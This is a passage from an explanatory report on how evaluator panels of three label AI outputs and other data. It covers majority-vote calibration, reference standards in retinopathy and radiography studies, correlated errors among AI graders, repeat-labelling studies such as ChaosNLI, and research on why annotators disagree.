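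Singer and colleagues tried two corrections. The standard one, *temperature scaling*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. The team chooses *T* using items with known answers. With *T* = 0.5, the probability of the majority answer in a 2–1 vote rises from 67% to 80%. But a probability of 100% stays at 100% whatever *T* is, so scaling alone cannot correct unanimous votes.

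The proposed correction averages the vote shares with Dawid–Skene's probabilities before scaling, so that one's underconfidence offsets the other's overconfidence.

| Expected calibration error, 39 human datasets | Uncorrected | Scaling alone | Averaging, then scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 11.98% | 10.64% | 8.48% |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.58% | 5.88% | 7.17% |

Averaging helped majority voting, but Dawid–Skene did worse with it than with scaling alone. Averaging worked best on the six datasets that were large and had many votes, where it cut majority voting's error from 12.31% to 1.92%. Both corrections need items with known answers. A team that has enough of these items and always uses three evaluators can more simply count how often its 3–0 and 2–1 labels are right and use those two percentages as its confidence in each kind of label.

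### What a majority of specialists missed

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues compared majority votes with adjudication by discussion. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

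By that consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had identified 185 of them (88.1%), more than any of the three specialists alone (74.4% to 82.1%). It had graded 22 of the 25 it missed as showing no disease. It did worse on mild disease, grading 58 of 125 cases as healthy. It wrongly reported moderate or worse disease in only 10 of the 1,603 photographs with mild or no disease. Discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

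A second panel of three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the same specialisation, graded the photographs independently, and their majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist examined each difference and found that in 69 cases the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 39 cases the panels disagreed about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and in 30 about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

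In a discussion, a panel member who sees something the other two overlooked can point it out, whereas in a vote the other two would win. Discussion also exposed differences in standards. Krause and colleagues found that the official definitions left grey areas between grades, and many disagreements disappeared once the specialists had agreed on more precise definitions.

The majority labels also hid an improvement in the AI model. When the researchers gave the model sharper images, its measured ability to detect mild or worse disease improved by less than 1% against those labels. Its AUC (the probability that it ranks a diseased image above a healthy one) rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against the consensus.

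However, the specialists reviewed only the photographs on which they had disagreed. If all three missed a lesion, the eye was recorded as healthy without further review. The study therefore measured how often split votes were wrong but not how often 3–0 votes were, and the majority may have caught less than 88.1% of the disease.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, used two separate panels to compare three ways of settling disagreements: majority voting, an any-flag rule (one radiologist's finding is enough) and written, anonymous discussion within each panel. Three radiologists from each panel examined each of 1,100 chest X-rays for six kinds of abnormality. The researchers had no scans or medical outcomes to confirm who was right, so they used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two panels' results agreed.

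| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any-flag rule | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best rule depended on why the radiologists disagreed. A fracture is easy to miss but hard to deny once someone has pointed it out, so disagreements about fractures almost always ended with the whole panel accepting the finding. The any-flag rule gave nearly the same benefit for fractures without discussion. The radiologists could all see cloudy areas but interpreted them differently, and for these areas the any-flag rule did no better than a single reader.

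Most disagreements about fluid in the lungs ended with the panel rejecting the finding. For one X-ray with a possible collapsed lung, discussion led the two panels to opposite conclusions. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence when the item is a judgment call than when someone can show the others what they missed.

Settling disagreements by discussion instead of a deciding vote doesn't always change the labels much. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compared the two methods where two pathologists disagreed when marking dividing cells in tumour images. In one, a third pathologist cast the deciding vote, and in the other, the original two reached a consensus. The totals differed by 30 cells, or 0.22%. Similar totals can hide differences over individual cells, but AI models trained on the two sets of labels also performed almost equally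 well.

### How far evaluators share their errors

Kohli's study directly measured shared errors among nine AI graders from seven model families. The graders decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority label from 100 people. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority answer was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% predicted for independent graders with the same error rates.

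Choosing graders from different companies helped little, since the graders in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies. Asking the graders to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more similar.

Human votes were more independent than AI graders' votes. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three datasets, while votes from nine AI graders were worth 2.2 to 2.5. Under the effective-votes formula, these figures imply that three people are worth about 2.3 to 2.6 independent votes and three AI graders about 1.7 to 1.8.

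A real panel could be worth less than the human estimate suggests, because Kohli drew ten votes at random from each item's 100 instead of following the same people across items. This method accounts for some items misleading more people than others, but it does not account for habits that particular evaluators share, such as those of three colleagues with the same training.

Evaluators' use of language models could make their votes even less independent. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* cites one estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models when producing text. It also cites a survey of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, in which 34% said they used language models for open-ended questions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* warns that fluent AI-written answers can hide inattention.

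These figures concern written answers. People may consult a model less often when they vote, because clicking "acceptable" takes less effort than writing a paragraph, but they could be just as tempted to hand over the judging of a long or technical output. Fully automated participants appear to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on a study that found very little sign of AI agents on nearly all the platforms it tested. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where 16% of the data appeared to come from bots, probably old-fashioned scripted ones.

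Majority votes can become less reliable when evaluators use the same model, even if they use it only some of the time. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 34% chance of copying the model's answer and otherwise judges independently, and that the model and each evaluator's own judgment are each right 80% of the time. Compared with fully independent judging, the error rate of 3–0 votes rises from 1.5% to 4.0%, and the accuracy of 2–1 votes falls from 80% to 75%. A check of individual accuracy would not reveal the change, because each evaluator is still right 80% of the time.

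### When the known answer is itself a judgment

Most of the "known answers" in these studies came from people, so they can be wrong. In Snow and colleagues' study, the workers' majority vote differed from the expert label on only one of the 177 sentences about presidents, and the workers were right. The expert label described the Egyptian president, who was making a visit, as the head of a company. The workers voted 9–1 against that label, and correcting it raised their score to 100%. A lopsided vote against a reference answer is a good reason to check the reference.

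A vote cannot expose an error in the reference answer when the evaluators make the same error. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined human labels for whether AI-written summaries were faithful to their source documents. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They suspected that people instead approve a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

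One test of whether people applied the strict rule had five language models judge each sentence separately in four widely used datasets. If people did apply it, their labels should follow the worst sentence in each summary. In two datasets, the human labels tracked the average of the sentences more closely than the worst one, whichever model judged them. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

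The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the dataset. A person checked a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

Adding evaluators who use the same lenient standard would make these labels more unanimous but no more correct. A stricter evaluator's correct objections would also count as errors against the reference. Asking people to judge each sentence separately would address the cause more directly.

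Where experts often disagree, researchers can at least test how much their conclusions depend on the choice of reference. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, researchers tested an AI system on prolonged seizures that doctors identify from recordings of brain activity. They scored the system against single reviewers, the majority of all reviewers, and the majority of every possible panel of three. If the score changes substantially from one panel of three to another, it partly depends on who was on the panel.

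## Repeated labelling: would another panel agree?

A subjective label has no correct answer to check a panel against, but researchers can still ask whether different evaluators would have chosen the same label. The three votes then estimate the opinion share, *q*, like a very small opinion poll.

### Three votes as a sample of opinion

Let *q* be the share of the population that holds the more popular of two answers. A panel of three returns that answer when at least two of its members hold it:

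probability that the panel returns the population's majority answer = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

This is the polynomial for majority accuracy with *q* in place of *p*, but it doesn't measure accuracy here. When 60% of the population would call a reply offensive, the panel labels it "offensive" with probability 0.648. In the other 35% of cases, the panel happens to contain two or three people from the 40% who disagree, and nobody has made a mistake.

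| Opinion share (*q*) | Panel returns the population's majority answer | Two separate panels choose the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 95% |

When evaluators are divided 60–40, a second panel of three agrees with the first only slightly more than half the time. Even among unanimous votes at this division, 23% are for the less popular answer. *STABLEVAL* (2026) shows that when even one label is decided by a single vote, as in a 2–1 split, drawing different evaluators can change the ranking of AI systems with close scores.

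### Working back from the vote to the population

In practice a team knows the votes and not *q*. To work backwards, it can start by treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Let *q* now stand for the share of the population that agrees with the panel's majority. After a 2–1 vote, the probability density of *q* is 12*q*²(1 − *q*), and after a 3–0 vote it is 4*q*³. The area under each curve above *q* = 0.5 is the probability that most of the population sides with the panel:

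- After a 2–1 vote, it is 11/16, or about 0.69.
- After a 3–0 vote, it is 15/16, or about 0.94.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) examines when to collect more labels for the same item. Slides on the paper describe this calculation as a way to measure how uncertain each label is. They also explain why the vote share alone isn't enough. Votes of 3–2 and 600–400 both give the majority 60%, but the chance that most of the population disagrees with the panel's majority is 34% after a 3–2 vote and almost zero after a 600–400 vote.

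List's rule that only the margin matters assumes that accuracy is known, so it does not apply to opinions. If *q* is unknown and has a uniform prior, the 507–493 vote in List's example gives only a 67% chance that most of the population agrees with the panel's majority, while the 12–0 vote gives more than 99.9%. A nearly even vote in a large panel is good evidence that the population is nearly evenly divided.

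The uniform prior is a guess about the items, which a team can check against its own agreement figures. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) defines kappa in terms of a population of possible judgments about each item. For a yes/no question, kappa is the variance of *q* across items divided by *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the average of *q*. If *q* is spread uniformly, its variance is 1/12 and its average is 1/2, so kappa is 0.33. A lower kappa means that more items divide people nearly evenly.

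The next table applies this to three kinds of material. It assumes that both answers are equally common overall and that *q* follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions, which Kraemer also uses.

| Kappa for single votes | Items divided 80–20 or more lopsidedly | Population sides with the panel after 2–1 / 3–0 | A new panel of three repeats the label after 2–1 / 3–0 |
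|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 4% | 61% / 81% | 55% / 66% |
| 0.33 | 40% | 69% / 94% | 63% / 86% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 71% / 97% | 66% / 92% |

In all three cases, a 2–1 label only weakly predicts what another panel would choose. How well a 3–0 label predicts this depends much more on the material. Where people are closely divided on most items, a new panel would change about a third of unanimous labels.

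### ChaosNLI: a hundred labels per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) compared existing labels with the votes of much larger panels. Its dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three language datasets, SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. For SNLI and MNLI items, evaluators read a short context and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For αNLI items, they read the beginning and end of a story and chose which of two events was more likely to have happened in between.

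| Source | Items | Original labels per item | Majority label changed | Another 100 people chose the same label as the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5, of which 3 agreed | 25.0% | 94% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5, of which 3 agreed | 31.8% | 86% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% | 97% |

The SNLI and MNLI figures describe contested items, because Nie and colleagues chose ones where only three of the five original labels matched. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI set and 5.1% of the full MNLI set. For comparison, a uniform prior gives a 34% chance that most of the population would disagree with a 3–2 majority on a yes/no question, which is close to the MNLI result and somewhat above the SNLI one.

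The αNLI items were not selected for disagreement, and their single labels were confirmed much more often than the 75% that a uniform prior would predict. Opinion on these items was usually either lopsided or closely divided. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a newer study of whether statements match images, collected five new votes per item. These votes confirmed the original single label less often than in αNLI, on 83% of items labelled as contradictions, 71% of neutral items and 69% of entailments (where the image supports the statement).

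One SNLI item described a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original evaluators marked "A woman is listening to music" as definitely correct. Of the 100 new evaluators, 93 chose "neither" and 7 agreed with the old label. Five people drawn at random from a population divided 93–7 would give the minority label a majority about 0.3% of the time, so one such case in a set of 10,000 items would not be surprising. On another item, about a person gliding with a parachute, the new votes split 50–50.

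Carelessness could explain most of the 7 dissenting votes in the headphones example, but not a split of 50 votes to 50. Nie and colleagues tested evaluators on items with near-unanimous answers before and during the work, and blocked those who did badly. The remaining evaluators were right on about 92% of these items.

The last column of the ChaosNLI table comes from a separate group of people who labelled 200 random items from each source. Even with 100 votes from each group, the two majority labels differed on 14% of the MNLI sample. A larger panel can reliably identify the majority label when opinion is divided 60–40, but when it is divided 50–50 the label still depends on chance.

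This limits what a score against majority labels can show. Language models from 2020 matched the majority on about 90% of the items with the most human agreement, but on only about 50% of those with the least. Most of the errors the models shared were on low-agreement items. Nie and colleagues question whether comparing models on such items is useful, since matching the label largely means guessing which side won a close vote.

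ChaosNLI does not settle whether its divided items lack a correct answer. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, reanalysed the SNLI part on the assumption that every item has one. The writer of each statement had intended it to be correct, incorrect or neutral, so the researchers treated that intention as the truth and the votes as imperfect attempts to recover it. Their statistical model, a relative of Dawid–Skene that treats all evaluators as equally skilled, gave a different label to 16.7% of the items that the majority had called neutral.

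Suppose 60 people vote "neutral", 40 "contradiction" and none "entailment". Read as a poll, this is a 60–40 majority for "neutral". But the model of Gruber and colleagues labels the item a contradiction, because under that model a truly neutral statement would get only about 7 votes for "contradiction" and 14 for "entailment". The model relies on the assumption that people confuse the categories at the same rates on every item, which is doubtful when some sentences are much more misleading than others. We cannot tell from the votes which reading is right. Kraemer had already noted that it may be hard in practice to collect enough independent judgments per item to distinguish errors about something that is either true or false from a real spread of opinion.

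### Many labels for each model output

The most direct recent experiment on model outputs is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It used 50 open-ended chatbot requests, each with many possible good answers. For each request, evaluators rated 15 responses on a five-point scale and gave their preference within each of 10 pairs of responses. Each response and each pair received 25 independent judgments, 31,250 in all.

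Evaluators often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their votes spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The responses in such a pair could have similar average ratings, so a split vote did not mean that either was poor. Jiang and colleagues point out that existing preference datasets typically have only about three judgments per item, too few to tell whether evaluators are evenly divided or the split arose by chance.

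*PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts. The researchers targeted prompts likely to cause disagreement and did not test model outputs, so the results do not show how often people disagree about ordinary chatbot replies.

Estimating how votes split takes more votes than finding the majority. At *q* = 0.6, the standard error of the vote share (its typical distance from *q*) is 28 percentage points with 3 votes, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained language models on random subsets of ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI labels. About 10 labels per item captured 87–95% of the improvement in matching the overall distribution of human answers. Learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 labels per item, because it depends on the less popular answers, which small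 samples often miss. The exact numbers are specific to this task and these models. Gruber and colleagues found a similar range: the boundaries between categories were unstable with 5 labels per item and fairly stable with 25.

### The reliability of a combined label

Most agreement coefficients compare individual evaluators, but people who keep only the combined label need to know how well it would repeat with another panel. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) defines *k-rater reliability* as the chance-corrected agreement between combined labels from separate panels of *k* people. The direct way to measure it is to label every item twice, using a different panel each time, combine each panel's judgments, and calculate an ordinary coefficient, such as Krippendorff's alpha, between the two sets of combined labels.

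Wong and Paritosh repeated the labelling of WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people rate from 1 to 10 for similarity in meaning. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two sets had an alpha of 0.574, but alpha rose to 0.940 when they compared the means of all 13 ratings. The averages that researchers use were therefore highly repeatable, even though individual ratings were only moderately so.

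The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which dates from 1910, predicts this improvement from the reliability of a single rating, *r*:

reliability of the mean of *k* ratings = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from dividing the variation in ratings into *V*, which comes from real differences between items, and *E*, which comes from evaluators differing over the same item. The reliability of one rating is *V*/(*V* + *E*). Averaging *k* independent ratings leaves *V* unchanged and divides *E* by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *V*/(*V* + *E*/*k*), which is equivalent to the formula.

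For three evaluators and a single-rating reliability of 0.59, the formula gives 1.77/2.18, or 0.81. If the single-rating reliability is only 0.30, it gives 0.90/1.60, or 0.56. For 13 ratings and *r* = 0.574, it predicts 0.946, very close to the 0.940 that Wong and Paritosh measured. Researchers still use the formula to decide how many ratings to collect. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing by language models, cites earlier creativity ratings in which a single-rating reliability of 0.39 implied 0.84 for the mean of eight ratings.

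The formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes. A majority label discards the difference between 2–1 and 3–0, so the formula can overstate its reliability. In the uniform case from the previous table, single votes have a kappa of 0.33, and the formula gives 0.60 for the share of "yes" votes in a panel of three. The kappa between the majority labels of two such panels is 0.49. A team can measure the reliability of its own majority labels by having two panels judge the same sample of items.

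Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting reliability for both single judgments and combined labels. Combined labels can be highly reliable even when the instructions are vague, because enough votes will average out almost any disagreement between individuals.

### Why a repeatable label is not a consensus

With enough evaluators, a majority label becomes repeatable even if the population is deeply divided. If the population stays split 60–40, a panel of 3 chooses the more popular label 65% of the time, a panel of 25 chooses it 85% of the time, and a panel of 101 chooses it 98% of the time. A panel of 1,001 is practically certain to choose it, so almost every new panel of that size would agree on the label, even though about 400 members of each panel would disagree with it.

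Reliability figures can hide this. If opinion always divides 60–40 on a set of yes/no items, in favour of "yes" on half of them and "no" on the rest, two randomly chosen people agree on 52% of the items, and kappa for single votes is 0.04. Yet the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the vote share of 1,001 people. Both figures are correct, because kappa measures how far people agree with one another, while the reliability of the vote share measures how precisely a large panel captures their disagreement.

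A small panel can also vote unanimously when evaluators as a whole are divided. With a uniform prior on the share of people who would agree with the label, a 3–0 vote still leaves a 41% chance that more than one person in five would dissent. Some evaluators may also dissent more often than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* found that in most of the eight tasks it examined, majority labels under-represented or ignored the views of a substantial number of evaluators. If the labels were more repeatable, those evaluators would be outvoted more consistently.

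Repeatability also holds only for panels drawn from the same population. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared two panels that had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries. Their average ratings for coherence had a correlation of only 0.04, even though each panel's average was reliable enough that a team would normally trust it (the Spearman–Brown reliability was 0.79 for three experts and 0.83 for five crowdworkers). The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written a summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system.

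Unlike the other panel, the experts could also see one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably made their ratings look more repeatable than independent ratings would have. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of expertise and procedure, and Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports less extreme differences in 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers. In 2,885 of these comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, but the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of those cases, and the two pairs named opposite winners in 9.2%. Chance could produce a conflict of this size without any difference between the groups. On yes/no questions with a uniform spread of opinion, two pairs drawn from one population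 would contradict each other on one in seven of the items where both pairs were unanimous. To find out whether experts and crowdworkers hold different views, researchers would also need to compare pairs of experts with each other, and pairs of crowdworkers with each other.

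## Studies of why evaluators disagree

Repeated labelling can show that a label is unstable, but not why people disagreed. A 2–1 vote has four common causes, each requiring a different response.

| Cause | Example of a 2–1 vote | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A chatbot correctly converts 2.5 kilometres to 2,500 metres. One evaluator misreads the answer as 25,000 and marks it wrong. | Outvote the dissenter |
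| An unclear instruction | A chatbot refuses to help a user pick a neighbour's lock. The question is whether "the exchange" is safe. Two evaluators judge the refusal and one judges the request. | Rewrite the instruction and label again |
| An ambiguous item | A user requests a short history of Georgia and the chatbot describes the country. One evaluator thinks the user meant the American state. | Allow several answers |
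| A difference of judgment or values | A chatbot tells a mild joke about priests. Two evaluators find it harmless and one finds it offensive. | Report the division |

A majority vote can correct the slip because two people are unlikely to misread the same number, although a misleading item can fool a whole panel. In the lock example, the vote only shows how most of the panel read the question.

These causes are not always distinct. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works on disagreement in language tasks and point out that a text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) adds that clarifying a safety policy often means making a value choice. If a team adds a rule that jokes about religion are acceptable, the dissenter in the last row has a clear instruction but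 may still find the joke offensive.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates disagreement caused by vague instructions from disagreement caused by ambiguous items, in tasks where people decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a sentence praising a "productive and successful year" is ambiguous. Readers who assume that the productivity led to the success may conclude that success requires productivity, while others may not. Clearer instructions can settle other cases, such as how to label a "statement" that is really a question and so cannot be true or false.

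Researchers can test for each cause of disagreement. If someone made a slip, they often correct it when they look again. If the instructions were vague, better ones should reduce disagreement. If an item is ambiguous, people can give different but sensible explanations for their labels. If people differ in judgment or values, the same people should disagree in similar ways across many items.

### Asking people to check their own labels

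In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure to separate mistakes from defensible differences. They took 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. Four evaluators (Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) decided whether each statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.

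At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it judged that their own explanation made sense.

Four evaluators read a text suggesting that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, then judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neither" because the text gives no upper limit, one chose "follows", and one chose "contradicts". The last two later rejected their own explanations, which left only "neither". Two colleagues still found the explanation for "contradicts" reasonable, so a check by other people would have kept a label that the evaluator who chose it had given up.

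Evaluators confirmed 89% of their own explanations. The unconfirmed ones affected 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). The items had 878 labels in total, counting each label once per item, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors therefore explained some of the disagreement, but a lot remained. Alpha rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three evaluators accepted, but part of that rise is automatic because this filter removes labels that other evaluators reject.

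Unpopular labels were more likely to be mistakes. Among the 100 labels that ranked lowest by votes from the panel of four, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Even so, people stood by most of these 100 labels a month later. Votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers were slightly less useful for finding errors, with 35 among the 100 labels they supported least.

These rates are probably higher than for ordinary items, because they come from items people had already disagreed on. The evaluators also saw one another's explanations before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded by a colleague's argument rather than noticing a slip.

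Individual evaluators also contradict themselves, giving inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to research by Abercrombie and colleagues that Xu and Jurgens cite. Inconsistency on this scale could split many panels by itself. Suppose three people have the same underlying views on a set of yes/no questions, but any two of their answers to a question differ 25% of the time, as one person's repeated answers would. The panel would then split on 37.5% of the questions.

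A follow-up, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), used the VariErr data to estimate how much disagreement came from the items and how much from the people. The study modelled whether a person accepted a label and its explanation. The largest source of variation was the judge (variance 1.16), because some people were much stricter than others. The item came next (0.94). Some pairs of people also accepted each other's reasoning unusually often or rarely (0.23), but who had written the explanation made almost no difference (0.02).

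Whether errors seemed to come mainly from the items or from the people labeling them depended on how an error was defined. Chew and colleagues found that error rates varied more between items than between people when they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, but nearly all the variation was between people when they counted only labels that the same person later rejected.

The researchers conclude that individual interpretations fit these data better than a single shared truth, but they call this evidence rather than proof. Two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. Four evaluators are also too few to estimate precisely how much people differ in general.

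### What divides people over AI responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why evaluators disagreed in two datasets in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four evaluators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. On 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, evaluators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference.

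The researchers sorted the disagreements in samples of these pairs into ten causes. The table gives the eight most common. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
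| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. In another example, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One response described the server in the first person, while the other showed a command prompt, as the real program would. A team could report that evaluators were divided over length in the necklace example and accept both readings of the PostgreSQL request.

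Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than evaluator error.

The percentages make the evidence for this conclusion look stronger than it is. The researchers inferred the causes from the requests and responses without asking the evaluators. None of the ten categories covers careless evaluators ("errors" means mistakes in the responses), so the method could not count disagreements caused by carelessness. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, which makes it easy to find a plausible reason for any disagreement. The three researchers who tested the categories also agreed only moderately on which ones applied, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

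Researchers can look for patterns across all of a person's labels instead of examining each disagreement separately. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* introduces a model for each evaluator that approximates the unwritten rules behind that person's safety labels. If one person's labels depend on the user's request and another's only on the chatbot's response, the two have probably understood the instructions differently.

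### Who the evaluators are

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* for studying whether people from different backgrounds judge a chatbot's safety differently. Its most balanced part contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe replies. The same 123 people in the United States rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups.

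Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. If they answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating of the reply was "unsafe", so two people could both vote "unsafe" for unrelated reasons. The researchers removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 people gave 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

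Which group's members agreed most with one another depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher chance-corrected agreement than other groups. When the researchers instead measured the share of a group that chose its most common answer, white raters agreed significantly more than other groups and multiracial raters significantly less. Neither measure shows whether a group was stricter. The groups were small, from 13 multiracial raters to 25 white raters.

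The largest reported difference was between the crowd and safety experts. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and on 4% the reverse. With about 100 votes per conversation, chance is unlikely to explain such a one-sided gap, so adding more people from the same crowd would probably not close it. The experts were part of the team that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard or noticed problems that the crowd missed.

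Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Even their quality filter requires judging whether a rater is sincere, because a person who rates everything "safe" could be careless or very permissive.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared how people in different countries rated social media comments, rather than chatbot replies. The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, all of whom said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated how offensive 40 comments were on a five-point scale, and at least three people per region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The researchers chose half the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement, and most of the rest because they mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion.

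Some comments divided the regions evenly. For one comment about transgender athletes, the majority label was "offensive" in the Arab world, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but "not offensive" in the other four regions. Cultural differences could explain this, but so could chance, because each regional majority may rest on only three people. If opinion were evenly divided in every region, the eight majorities would split 4–4 on 27% of comments.

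Agreement across the whole collection is better evidence, and it suggests that region explains only a small part of the disagreement. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 between people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. Western Europeans agreed with each other only slightly more than with people from elsewhere.

The participants also completed a questionnaire about moral values, and Davani and colleagues used the answers to sort them into six groups. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Members of one group agreed with one another more than people within any region did, but members of another agreed with one another less than they did with people outside the group.

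An evaluator's background is a poor predictor of their individual votes. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging word similarity. But background can matter a great deal for some material. They cite research in which members of a community interpreted gang-related language differently from academic evaluators. In such cases, the outvoted evaluator may understand the language better than the majority.

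Raters' individual habits also affect how much a set of ratings can show. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used the DICES ratings to simulate comparisons between two AI models. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. A strict rater tends to be strict on many items, so 350 votes from one person are less informative than 350 votes from different people.

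### A view held by one person in five

Suppose 20% of a population finds a certain kind of reply offensive and 80% does not. A panel of three labels it "offensive" only if at least two members hold the minority view:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

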